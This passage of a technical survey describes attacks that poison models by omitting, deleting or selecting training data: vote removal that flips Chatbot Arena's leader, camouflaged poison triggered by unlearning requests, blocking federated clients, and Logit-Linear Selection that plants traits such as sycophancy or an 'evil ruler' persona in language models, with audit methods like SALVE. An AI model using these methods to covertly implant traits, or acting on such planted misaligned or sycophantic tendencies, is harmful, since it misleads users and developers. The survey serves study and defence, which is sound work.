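Two chatbots with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a gap of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring one about a 55% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. This is equivalent to logistic regression where, for each match between chatbots i and j, x has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and the label is whether i won.

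The earlier calculation therefore applies to votes. Deleting a vote shifts the gradient by (1 − p)x, where p is the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded result, so deleting an upset has much more effect than deleting an expected result. Both of the dropped votes were upsets, in which GPT-4-0125-preview, a preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4, lost to Vicuna-13b (ranked 22nd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7b (ranked 45th). If the fitted model had given Vicuna a 10% chance of winning, deleting that vote would have had 90% of the effect of reversing it.

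The top two models, GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview, a slightly older version of the same model, were also extremely close. The paper is inconsistent about which was ahead before the deletion, but it must have been the older one, since removing two of GPT-4-0125-preview's defeats can only have helped it. In an earlier version of the analysis, which left out ties, GPT-4-0125-preview came first and had won 55.17% of its decisive matches against its rival, so it seems the treatment of ties alone could swap them. In that earlier analysis, nine votes out of 39,716 were enough to change the leader.

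To test how much the narrow margin mattered, Huang, Shen and colleagues removed every match involving the second-placed model. Dropping 38 votes was then enough to change the leader. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63 votes, still only 0.1% of the votes. Ranking by confidence intervals, which allows statistically indistinguishable models to share a place, was more robust than ranking by raw scores, but dropping 29 votes still changed the top of the ranking.

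Deleting votes at random had far less effect. In each of 100 trials, the researchers dropped a random 1% of the votes, about 575, and the same model stayed on top in 77 of the trials. An attacker who can see the votes and choose which to delete can therefore do more with two deletions than random deletion usually does with hundreds.

Some rankings are less fragile. MT-Bench uses a smaller set of carefully written questions, judged mostly by graduate students, and changing its top model required deleting 83 of 2,575 votes, or about 3%. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that expert judges and better questions may explain the difference. In a ranking of NBA teams, by contrast, removing less than 0.05% of nearly 110,000 games changed the top of the ranking, probably because the best teams are so evenly matched.

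The two decisive votes in Chatbot Arena may have been mistakes. The researchers showed both pairs of replies to GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, and each time it chose the reply that the voter had rejected. Broderick, also an author of this study, told MIT News in February 2026 that the voters might have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which reply was better. Anyone who deleted such votes could therefore plausibly call it quality control.

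### What the estimates miss

All of these searches add up the effects of single deletions, but the effect of deleting a group can be very different from that sum. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for realistic cases where this difference matters. They used linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, and tested whether each method could reverse the slope by dropping at most 1% of the points.

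A single extreme point can make the influence estimate fail. In one test, 1,000 points followed a line with a slope of about −1, and one more point lay a million units away along both axes. That point moved the fitted slope to nearly +1, so deleting it would have reversed the sign. But the fitted line passed almost exactly through the point, so its error was close to zero. The influence estimate multiplies this error by a measure of how unusual the point's position is, which was also close to zero for a point this far out. The method of Broderick and colleagues therefore dropped an ordinary point instead, and the slope stayed positive.

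Unusual points in a group can also hide one another's influence, which statisticians call masking. Huang, Burt and colleagues put ten points far from the other 1,000, which changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Deleting any one of the ten barely changed the slope because the other nine remained. Adding up the effects of single deletions identified the wrong set, even when each effect was calculated exactly. The same thing happened when the main group of points varied so little from left to right that it hardly determined a slope on its own.

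A slower method passed all of these tests. Like the greedy search in Targeted Data Omission, it deletes one point at a time and recalculates before choosing the next, but it is practical here because linear regression has a quick formula for the effect of each deletion. Other researchers have constructed datasets on which this method fails too.

If retraining confirms that a set of changes flips the outcome, the size of the set is an upper limit on the number of changes needed, because a better search might find a smaller set. Huang, Shen and colleagues refitted the Chatbot Arena ranking without two votes and confirmed the flip, so two were enough regardless of how good the estimates were. If retraining doesn't confirm the flip, the size of the set is not a limit. A search can also miss sets that would work. The removal search found a set for only 12% of the essays, but deletions might still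 flip the predictions for the other 88%.

The comparison between removal and relabelling has the same weakness, perhaps more so for removal. The removal sets contained hundreds of points, and summing the effects of single points becomes less reliable as a set grows. Each deletion also makes H smaller, so the remaining points constrain the parameters less and the next deletion can move the parameters further, which the simple sum leaves out. Relabelling doesn't change H at the starting parameters, because H for logistic regression doesn't depend on the labels. On the loan data, recalculating the estimates along the way cut the average removal set from 965.4 points to 440.4, and a greedy search might reduce it further. Yang, Xu and Yu didn't run a refined search for relabelling, so those sets might shrink too.

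The ratios of 4.6 to 8.3 are therefore best read as a comparison of two search methods on simple models, and the true minimum for either operation is unknown. The calculation with p is a firmer reason to expect a gap, but it too applies only to logistic regression and small changes. For other models, Yang, Jain and Wallace point to datamodels, a method that trains the same model many times on different subsets of the data and learns to predict the effect of leaving samples out. This method can handle neural networks, but it requires the repeated retraining that influence functions avoid.

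## Omission through deletion requests and blocked participants

Outsiders can omit training data without breaking in, although researchers often doubt this. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to erase their records, and the company may then have to remove those records' effect on its models too. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses such deletion requests, even though it calls attackers who modify or delete training points "less easily motivated" than attackers who add them. When the training data stay on many separate devices, someone who controls part of the network can also stop some devices from contributing.

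### What a provider does with a deletion request

Deleting a record from a database doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the record's influence from the model. If someone asks a provider to forget the records O from the training set S, the provider should end up with a model that closely resembles one trained on S \ O. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye et al., 2024) divides the methods into two kinds.

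In exact unlearning, the provider retrains the model from scratch without the deleted records. To save time, the provider can split the data into parts in advance, train a separate model on each part and retrain only the models whose parts have changed.

In approximate unlearning, the provider adjusts the parameters of the existing model. One method uses the influence estimate from the previous section to calculate the update. Another, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by moving the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on the records to be forgotten. Providers have good reason to avoid retraining. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of 34 days on 1,024 graphics processors for training GPT-3 once, and points out that a company running a model for someone else may not hold the training data.

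With exact unlearning, a request to delete genuine, unaltered records is an omission in the class Rem_b. But people can normally delete only their own records, which limits what an attacker gains. Suppose other people contributed the records C and the attacker contributed A. If the attacker then deletes O, a part of A, the training set becomes

(C ∪ A) \ O = C ∪ (A \ O)

The attacker could have produced the same set by contributing only A \ O in the first place, but a deletion request lets them choose when to remove the records and study the model before deciding what to delete. To omit someone else's records, the attacker would have to persuade that person to make the request, or impersonate them.

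### Requests for genuine records

Few published attacks rely on genuine deletions alone. The survey *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025) describes one by Zhao and colleagues, in which the attacker either submits all its requests at once or spreads them out to do more damage with less risk of detection. Each possible deletion has an on/off variable, which the attacker replaces with a smooth approximation, much as Carreau and colleagues used fractional weights.

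*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses similar on/off variables to attack language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The attacker looks for a subset of the training data whose removal makes the model produce the reasoning and answer the attacker wants. The attack gets weaker as the reasoning gets longer. The attack may not rely on omission alone, since the paper also describes the data to be deleted as "perturbed".

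In a side experiment in *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 3,000 random sets of CIFAR-10 training images for each set size and made a model forget each set by gradient ascent. The model's error on the remaining training images was 3.8% after it forgot an ordinary set of ten images and 30.9% after it forgot the most harmful set of ten.

Ten images are only 0.02% of the training set, so their absence can hardly explain this. In the experiments with exact unlearning, the choice of images mattered slightly more as the sets grew, whereas with gradient ascent it mattered most for small sets. The damage therefore probably came mainly from the update, a single step calculated from just ten images, rather than from the missing data.

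Honest requests can also be far from random. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that many tests of unlearning methods choose the records to delete at random, and proposes more realistic patterns. In one, people first delete the records on which the model has the highest loss. In another, they start with the records an outsider could most confidently identify as training data. The first pattern could easily look like an attack because, as the earlier calculation for logistic regression showed, deleting a record moves the model furthest when the model fits that record badly.

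Genuine deletions can also expose other people's data, even with perfect retraining. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published median. Suppose five salaries are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, so the median is 40. If the person earning 60 withdraws and the lower of the two middle values is published as the new median, that figure is 30, which reveals another person's salary. For one specially constructed task, Cohen and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting those records one at a time. This attacker wants to learn the data rather than change the model's behaviour, so the attack isn't poisoning in the usual sense.

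### Poison with removable camouflage

The attack by Di and colleagues is addition followed by omission:

1. The attacker adds poison images that would make the model misclassify one chosen target, along with camouflage images that cancel their effect.
2. The provider trains on everything, and the model classifies the target correctly.
3. The attacker asks the provider to forget the camouflage.
4. The provider retrains without it, and the model misclassifies the target.

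One example is a social media platform that filters out indecent images. An attacker who wants the filter to pass a damaging picture of a politician could prepare the attack months ahead and make the deletion request just before an election.

The attacker makes the poison with gradient matching, a method from Geiping and colleagues. To make the camouflage, the attacker uses the same method in reverse, slightly altering images from the target's true class so that their combined gradient pushes the network toward the correct label for the target.

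A simpler camouflage works when there are two classes, +1 and −1, and the loss is −y·f(x). The attacker adds a copy of each poison with the opposite label, and the two losses, −y·f(x) and +y·f(x), cancel exactly. However, one label in each pair is wrong, and a provider could find the pairs by searching for identical images with different labels.

On CIFAR-10, Di and colleagues used a poison set and a camouflage set, each equal to 0.6% of the training data, or about 300 images, with pixel changes of at most 16. They ran five trials per network. They tested the camouflage only in trials where the poison worked, so the success rate of the whole attack is the poison's success rate multiplied by the camouflage's.

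| Network | Poison works | Camouflage hides it | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| ResNet-34 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60% | 33% | 20% |

The last two rows each represent a single success. Di and colleagues argue that even a low rate is dangerous because the attacker can try several versions privately and use one that works.

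Hiding the poison also uses up part of the attacker's budget. In another ResNet-18 test with six trials, an attack with a budget of 2% of the training data succeeded 83% of the time when the whole budget went to poison. The overall success rate was about 67% when the same budget was split equally between poison and camouflage.

After the deletion, the training set contains the clean data and the poison, just as in an ordinary gradient-matching attack. The camouflage lets the model pass any test before release and lets the attacker choose when the attack begins. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent the attack, because retraining triggers it. The attack also worked against one approximate method, in which the provider stores the parameter changes from every training batch and later subtracts those from batches that contained the deleted records.

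Di and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's design and can calculate gradients on a trained model. Later attacks relax this assumption. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker prepares a camouflaged backdoor using only its own data, without access to the provider's model. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the attacker also works without that access, but uses correctly labelled samples that it prepares using surrogate models.

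*Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) reverses the order, with the attacker adding a backdoor, using it, and then asking the provider to forget the poisoned samples. These samples all have correct labels, partly because a request to delete mislabelled ones would look suspicious. If the provider complies, investigators can no longer find the added samples in the dataset.

An attacker can even contribute data that improves the model, then do damage by withdrawing it. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker condenses the information from many samples into a few before contributing them. Withdrawing these samples, which made up no more than 1% of the training data, lowered accuracy by up to 50%. Exact retraining should prevent this, because it would use only C, the data the provider would have had without the attacker. The damage must therefore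 come from approximate unlearning, which is also the only kind of unlearning that Ma and colleagues list for their attack.

### Records that were never in the training set

In the main attack in *Unlearn and Burn*, the attacker asks to have records forgotten that the provider never trained on. This omits no training data, since S \ O = S. Exact retraining would change nothing, but an approximate unlearning method may still update the model.

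To prepare the request, the attacker takes a few training images, simulates the provider's unlearning step and adjusts the pixels to make the resulting model perform as badly as possible on everything else. When the attacker had full access to the model, ten altered images lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 80 percentage points. On ImageNet, ten images lowered it by 35 points and 100 lowered it by 88. The attacker can also start from random pixels instead of real training images. Ten images made this way lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on its training data by 67 points.

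An attacker who could only query the model's loss did less damage on CIFAR-10, lowering accuracy by an average of 36 points with ten images. The summary of *Unlearn and Burn* gives a test accuracy of 8.5% after this black-box attack, but the paper's detailed results don't support that figure. The largest drop they show is 38 points, from a starting accuracy of nearly 90%.

Hu, Wang and colleagues had earlier described a similar attack, in which users request the deletion of altered versions of records they actually contributed. The user blends in images from a different task, or moves the record closer to the model's decision boundary, so that the provider removes more than the model learned from the original record.

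Language models may be vulnerable to deletion requests that contain nothing false. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), the attacker submits ordinary deletion requests about other subjects, and the model loses knowledge about a target that none of the requests included. The attacker needs no access to the training data or the model's internals. The provider carries out the unlearning properly, and the harm is a side effect.

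### Blocking participants in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices or organizations, called clients, train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a few clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the changes, which the server averages. An attacker who blocks a client's update prevents that client's data from influencing the model in that round.

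Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, studied an attacker who can block participants, for instance by taking over a router. They suggest that a government could use the attack to make a word-prediction model worse in a minority language. Encryption hides the contents of the updates, but the attacker can still see who takes part in each round. The attacker can also join as an ordinary client and receive the shared model f_t after every round t.

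The attacker collects some examples D* of the class it wants to damage, and calculates how much each round improved the model on them:

L_t = loss of f_(t−1) on D* − loss of f_t on D*

The attacker credits this improvement to every client in the round and averages each client's credits over time. Clients that hold data from the target class tend to have the highest averages. After 30 rounds, the attacker starts blocking the top few clients and keeps updating the list.

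The table shows the final accuracy on the target class in experiments where 15 clients held that class. The experiments used 100 clients in total for EMNIST (handwritten digits) and 60 each for FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) and DBPedia (short texts). The columns for chosen clients show results with encrypted traffic.

| Dataset | No attack | 5 random clients blocked | 5 chosen | 10 chosen | 15 chosen |
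|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 80% | 82% | 78% | 76% | 71% |
| FashionMNIST | 55% | 53% | 38% | 13% | 1% |
| DBPedia | 53% | 54% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Blocking chosen clients could reduce the model's accuracy on a class to almost zero, while blocking random ones had little effect. The attack did poorly on EMNIST because the attacker had trouble finding the right clients to block. After 30 rounds, the attacker had correctly identified about 5 of the 15 on average, compared with 10 on DBPedia. When traffic was encrypted, overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average.

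Severi and colleagues highlight a case in which blocking five clients cut accuracy on another DBPedia class from 87% to 17%. The traffic in that case was unencrypted, which they don't expect in practice, but accuracy still fell to 22% with encryption.

Each DBPedia client held 1,000 texts, so blocking five clients excluded 5,000 of 60,000 texts, or 8.3%, from later rounds. Under the square-root cap of Barash and colleagues, an attacker could omit only 244. The attack also damages a whole class, so its success does little to show whether omission can change one chosen prediction.

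The same study compares omission with poisoned updates from malicious clients, who relabel the target class in their own data and multiply their updates by ten. Without a defence, the poisoned updates did more damage than blocking the same number of clients. Blocking did more damage when the server used clipping, a common defence that limits the size of each update but can't restore missing ones. On one EMNIST class with a normal accuracy of 80%, blocking seven clients with unencrypted traffic reduced accuracy to 59%, poisoning with seven reduced it to 66%, and doing both reduced it to 40%.

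In Severi and colleagues' defence, the server runs the attacker's calculation to find the most helpful clients, then selects them twice as often. This raised accuracy to 97% on the DBPedia class where the attack had cut it to 22%, which is higher than without an attack. The server has an advantage over the attacker because it usually sees each client's update, while the attacker sees only the combined result. But the server must have examples of the threatened class, and the defence can't help if the attacker blocks every client who holds that class.

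Federated systems may also accept deletion requests. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that is one of several banks training a shared credit-rating model and wants the model to give another bank's customer a low rating. The attacker uses influence functions to find which of its own records matter most for that customer's rating. Deleting those records alone was ineffective, partly because the server combines data from many clients. The attacker therefore alters the records' features to resemble the customer's before requesting their removal. This succeeded 80% of the time with a malicious-request rate of only 0.3%. The attacking bank's updates were unusually large in the early rounds, so the paper proposes that the server scale down such updates.

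### Checking requests

A provider could keep a hash of each training record, a short code that changes if the record changes, and reject any deletion request whose record doesn't match a stored hash. This would block requests that use altered or invented records, but also some honest ones, such as a request from a user who has only a compressed copy of a photograph.

Huang, Liu and colleagues tested six checks that tolerate small differences, and none reliably separated attacks from honest requests. When the attacker made only small changes, the altered images were often closer to the stored originals than ordinary JPEG copies were. It is safer to use the submitted image only to find the closest stored record, and then forget that record. The attacker can then choose only among genuine records, which limits the attack to omission.

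For language models, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that users submit only a name or similar identifier, and that the provider work out what the model should forget. This would prevent attackers from submitting crafted text, but they could still make ordinary requests that damage the model's knowledge of a related subject.

The table shows what the attackers must know and what two safeguards would achieve. The safeguard entries are partly inferred from how each attack works.

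| Attack | Knowledge of other people's data | Matching requests to stored records | Exact retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful set of genuine records (Huang, Liu and colleagues) | A way to measure the model's loss on it | Doesn't help | Prevents most of the damage from small sets |
| Poison with camouflage (Di and colleagues) | Gradients from a trained model, for instance through access to the training data | Doesn't help | Triggers the attack |
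| Condensed helpful data (Ma and colleagues) | Full, partial or none | Doesn't help | Prevents it |
| Records never in the training set (Huang, Liu and colleagues) | A sample of it, or queries that return the loss | Stops it if the match is exact | Prevents it |
| Altered records in federated learning (Chen, Lin and colleagues) | None beyond the target record | Unavailable, since the server holds no records | Unreliable if the attacker retrains its own part |
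| Blocked clients (Severi and colleagues) | None, but needs examples of the target class | No request to check | Not applicable |

Camouflaged poisoning is the hardest of these to refuse, because the attacker asks to remove records it did contribute, and the provider may be legally required to comply. Retesting the model after each deletion would catch a general loss of accuracy, but probably not a change to one prediction that nobody tested.

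## Giving a language model a trait by choosing which examples to keep

People who prepare training data for a language model often keep only part of a large collection. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that this selection can give the model a new trait, such as a habit of bringing up elephants, even if none of the kept examples mentions them. Their method, Logit-Linear Selection (LLS), is a behaviour-targeted attack that works by omitting training examples.

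They wanted to explain effects like subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. In that work, a "teacher" model told to love owls wrote sequences of random-looking numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This method adds new samples to the training data, and it works best when the two models are closely related. According to Stanford's reading-group slides *Subliminal Effects* (2026), numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5. LLS instead uses existing examples, and its effects carry over to unrelated models.

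### Scoring preference pairs

Developers often train chatbots on preference data, especially for qualities such as helpfulness, where there is no single right answer. Each example has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. One common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

−log σ(β[h(r⁺) − h(r⁻)]), where h(r) = log P(r | p) − log P_ref(r | p)

Here P is the probability the model being trained gives to a response, P_ref is the probability given by a frozen copy made before training, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

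To use LLS, the attacker describes the trait in a system prompt s, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message. For example, s might tell the model that it loves owls. The attacker then uses a selector model to give each pair the score

w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

The first bracket is how strongly the selector favours the preferred response with the system prompt, and the second is how strongly it favours that response without the system prompt. Suppose the user's prompt is a request for tips on saving money. Without the system prompt, the preferred response has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one has −42, a gap of 2. With the owl system prompt, they have −43 and −46.5, a gap of 3.5, so the pair scores 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. The system prompt made both responses less likely, since neither mentions owls, but it lowered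 the rejected one's log-probability more.

The rest of the method is simple:

1. The attacker divides each score by the length of the responses and discards pairs with negative scores.
2. The attacker keeps a chosen fraction of the pairs, starting with the highest scores.
3. The victim trains on those pairs without the system prompt.

Scoring a pair requires four log-probabilities and no training, so scoring 740,000 pairs takes about 3 million short calculations. By contrast, the greedy search described earlier retrains the model to test each possible omission.

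### Why many weak correlations add up

The explanation starts from a huge imaginary table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every combination of prompt and response. Each cell holds log P(r | p, s). In 2025, Golowich, Liu and Shetty found that tables of this kind are approximately low-rank for real language models. This means that a fairly short list of numbers for each row, φ(s), and another for each column, ψ(p, r), are enough to reconstruct most of the table:

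log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

"Fairly short" here means about 10,000 numbers. If ∅ stands for an empty system prompt, the trait corresponds to the direction v = φ(s) − φ(∅), and the score becomes

w ≈ v · [ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)]

A pair's score therefore measures how far its difference vector, the part in brackets, points along v. In lecture notes that share the paper's title, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) add a working hypothesis that training mostly changes φ(∅) rather than ψ. Under this hypothesis, training moves φ(∅) roughly in the direction of the sum of the difference vectors. If that sum points along v, the model behaves as if it had the system prompt.

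The sum of the difference vectors can point roughly along v even if no single one does. Suppose every difference vector has length 1, with a component of 0.02 along v and the rest in a random direction, so that each is almost at right angles to v. Across 25,000 pairs, the components along v add up to 500, while the random parts mostly cancel and add up to a length of only about √25,000, or 158. The sum is then within about 18 degrees of v.

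Real examples are less random than this. In ordinary fine-tuning data, which has one approved answer per prompt, the examples may all push the model towards some other behaviour as well, and those small pushes also add up. Aden-Ali and colleagues therefore expect selection to work less well on such data than on preference pairs, which push the model in more varied directions.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), a lecture by one of the method's inventors, gives an informal version of their theorem. If the selector is nearly the same model as the student before training and the low-rank approximation holds, DPO on the selected pairs changes the student's preferences in a way that correlates with the changes the system prompt would have caused. The theorem guarantees some correlation but doesn't determine how often the trait will appear in conversation.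 It also doesn't cover unrelated students, for which the attack relies on different models having similar ψ. The Stanford slides leave open whether low rank explains the effect.

### Elephants, foreign languages and an evil ruler

The original experiments used Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training helpful assistants. The selector was OLMo2-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers kept the top tenth of the pairs and removed examples directly related to the trait.

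| Trait | System prompt | Filter | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal preference | Love one animal and bring it up in everything | No mention of the animal | Answers that mention the animal |
| Foreign language | Only ever speak one language | English examples only | Answers in that language |
| Misaligned persona | Be an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity | Nothing directly related to the prompt | Answers that a language model judges to be misaligned |

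For the first two traits, the researchers asked ten general-knowledge questions and sampled 100 answers to each. The student models showed all three traits without a system prompt. When asked to explain budgeting, one compared large unexpected bills to "the elephant in the bushes". Another proposed to punish dissent and suppress rivals when asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as a king. According to *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the same selected subset also worked on models with other architectures.

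The students that switched language had learned the new language in pretraining, since the selected data contained only English. Syla and Li describe subliminal effects in general as bringing out tendencies that a model already has. Selection can therefore make a model speak Spanish if it already knows Spanish, but it probably couldn't teach the model a fact that appears nowhere in its training.

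Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, repeated the attack with a random control. They used a much smaller model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, to score 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5 and select two subsets of 25,000, one for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one for misalignment. They trained that model and four unrelated models on each subset. They measured sycophancy by asking 500 factual questions in which the user suggested an answer, and comparing accuracy when the suggestion was right with accuracy when it was wrong. They measured misalignment by counting harmful answers to 35 open-ended questions. Each subset increased its intended trait compared with both the untrained model and a model trained on 25,000 random pairs, so the effect came from the choice of pairs rather than the reduced size of the dataset.

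The trait may be easier to see in these subsets than in those from the animal experiments. Hu and colleagues filtered the data for length and duplicates, but they mention no filter for content. They also cut every response to its first 20 tokens, which would preserve a flattering opening. Some of the sycophancy could therefore come from pairs in which the preferred response openly flatters the user, and a careful reader might notice the flattery.

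The victim's training settings also matter, and an attacker who only supplies the data can't choose them. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, planted a love of owls using pairs from four other preference datasets. On one of them, SHP, the trait barely appeared at β = 0.02 and grew stronger when they raised β from 0.04 to 0.16. This fits poorly with the simple version of the theory, since Shetty's lecture mostly considers what happens as β approaches zero. Where the trait transferred, it was also stronger in students trained with low-rank adapters, which restrict how each weight matrix can change, than in students whose parameters could all change freely. Feng and colleagues suspect that the trait is a simple change to the model, and that restricting training favours simple changes.

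### Omission with a very large budget

An LLS attacker who keeps 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, or about 3%, omits the other 715,000, so the attack belongs to the class Rem_b with b = 715,000. The square-root cap that Barash and colleagues set for changing a single prediction would allow only 860 omissions. Omitting so few pairs would leave the dataset almost intact, whereas an LLS attacker must be able to discard most of it.

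Selecting examples is clean-label, like any omission. Hu and colleagues also cut the responses to 20 tokens, which modifies the samples, so their experiment isn't pure omission. But they cut the responses in the random control in the same way, so the cutting can't explain the difference in results.

An attacker who could also flip labels would have more pairs to choose from. Swapping r⁺ and r⁻ changes the sign of w, so every pair that LLS discards for its negative score would become usable. However, the dataset would then mark as preferred some responses that the original labellers had rejected, and a checker might notice. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) explores a related method, in which one model judges number sequences and another learns from its preferences. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), the attacker instead adds samples. A prompted model generates biased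 stories, code and maths solutions, and the attacker filters out any that mention the demographic group concerned.

### When the attacker is the curator

In most poisoning attacks, someone interferes with a dataset that the victim would otherwise have used. A curator does not need to interfere, because choosing examples is the curator's job. There may be no original dataset that everyone would recognize as clean.

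Whether LLS counts as poisoning therefore depends on whether the person training the model wants the trait. If a developer uses it to make its own chatbot more cheerful, that is ordinary data selection, and Shetty lists this use among the possible applications. If a curator publishes the same subset as a general-purpose dataset without saying how they chose it, anyone who trains a model on it may give the model a trait they didn't ask for. This fits the definition of poisoning, with the full collection as the clean dataset S and the published subset as S'.

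A third use falls between the two. Shetty asks whether the "attack" could watermark a dataset. The owner would plant a harmless trait, then check other companies' models for it to find out who had trained on the data. Those models' users wouldn't have agreed to the trait, but the owner would be planting it to protect the dataset, not to harm them.

The curator may also be software. Feng and colleagues point out that language models now filter pretraining data and label preferences. An attacker who could change such a model's system prompt might influence the selection without directly changing the dataset, although the LLS experiments don't test this.

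### Recovering the trait from the data

Since inspecting samples one by one can't reveal an omission, Hu and colleagues look for a system prompt that would have nearly the same effect as training on the whole dataset. Their method, SALVE, has three steps:

1. The defender replaces the model's system prompt with adjustable vectors and trains only those vectors on the suspect data, leaving the model unchanged.
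2. The defender asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into text.
3. The defender builds up the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that fit the data best.

They prove that if a model with a system prompt generated the data, no other system prompt fits it better on average. They prove a similar result for LLS, but only for a variant that uses the scores as soft labels, which the attack doesn't normally do.

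To test SALVE on the selected pairs, they ran it three times on each of the five models for each trait. Claude Sonnet 5 read each recovered prompt and predicted five ways in which training might change the model, and a second copy judged whether any of them matched the planted trait. The score is the share of ten such attempts that succeeded. It averaged 0.62 for sycophancy and 0.74 for misalignment, and was almost always near zero on random pairs. The sycophancy results varied widely:

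| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B (the selector) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Rnj-1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Five of the 15 runs missed the trait almost completely. One recovered prompt told the model to be mean, nearly the opposite of sycophancy, and another asked for sarcasm and cat pictures. At least one run per model scored 0.8 or more, but a defender who didn't know the trait would have to work out which of the three prompts was right. The auditor can also raise false alarms. One run on the random pairs produced an empty prompt that still scored 0.4 for sycophancy, so the auditor may sometimes guess sycophancy without evidence.

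LARGO, an earlier method that also turns trained vectors into text, scored at most 0.42 on misalignment, less than SALVE. On sycophancy, one version of LARGO averaged 0.70, slightly more than SALVE, but both averages are too uncertain to show which method is better.

In separate tests with number sequences, SALVE often recovered the teacher's trait even when students trained on the data showed little sign of it. A trait that doesn't appear under one set of training choices may appear under another, so a defender who only tests a trained model could wrongly conclude that the data are safe.

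Hu and colleagues tested SALVE mainly on datasets built to carry one trait that a sentence or two could describe. They caution that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effects. A curator might therefore be able to hide a harmful trait behind a stronger, harmless one.

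## What each operation can and cannot achieve in theory

The experiments described so far used different learners, datasets and goals, so they can't show which operation is stronger in general. A theoretical comparison is fairer because it can vary only the operation.

### A vote among neighbours

Suppose a learner labels a target by a vote among all training points within a fixed distance of it. Five of these points belong to the true class and two to the class the attacker wants. Relabelling one of the five as the attacker's class moves a vote from one side to the other, which narrows the gap by two. Adding a point of the attacker's class or omitting one of the true class narrows it by only one. The table shows how many changes the attacker needs to win outright.

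| Votes for the true class and the attacker's | Relabellings | Additions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 and 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 and 0 | 3 | 6 | Impossible |
| 0 and 0 | Impossible | 1 | Impossible |

Omission works as well as addition when the attacker's class has at least one vote, but it cannot make that class win when it has none. If the vote is five to none against the attacker's class, omitting all five opposing examples leaves the neighbourhood empty, and the learner has to fall back on a default. That may satisfy an attacker who only wants to get rid of the correct answer.

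The fixed distance limits how much each omission can narrow the gap. If the learner instead counted the labels of the seven nearest points, however far away they were, each omission would bring in the next nearest point. If that point belonged to the attacker's class, the omission would narrow the gap by two, as relabelling does.

Much the same arithmetic applies to a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors. Only samples on which the true rule and a wrong rule disagree affect which of the two has fewer errors. If there are 100 such samples, all labelled as the true rule predicts, a wrong rule that mislabels the target has fewer errors after 51 relabellings or 101 additions. Omitting all 100 only produces a tie. These numbers are minimums, since the wrong rule may also need fewer errors than other rules that label the target correctly. In logistic regression, the gap between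 relabelling and omission is often wider because omitting a sample that the model already fits well has little effect, as calculated earlier.

### Contaminating a whole distribution

For large datasets it is easier to work with shares than with counts. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, set out the standard definitions. In additive contamination, a model that goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964, the learner's data come from a mixture

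D' = (1 − η)D + ηE

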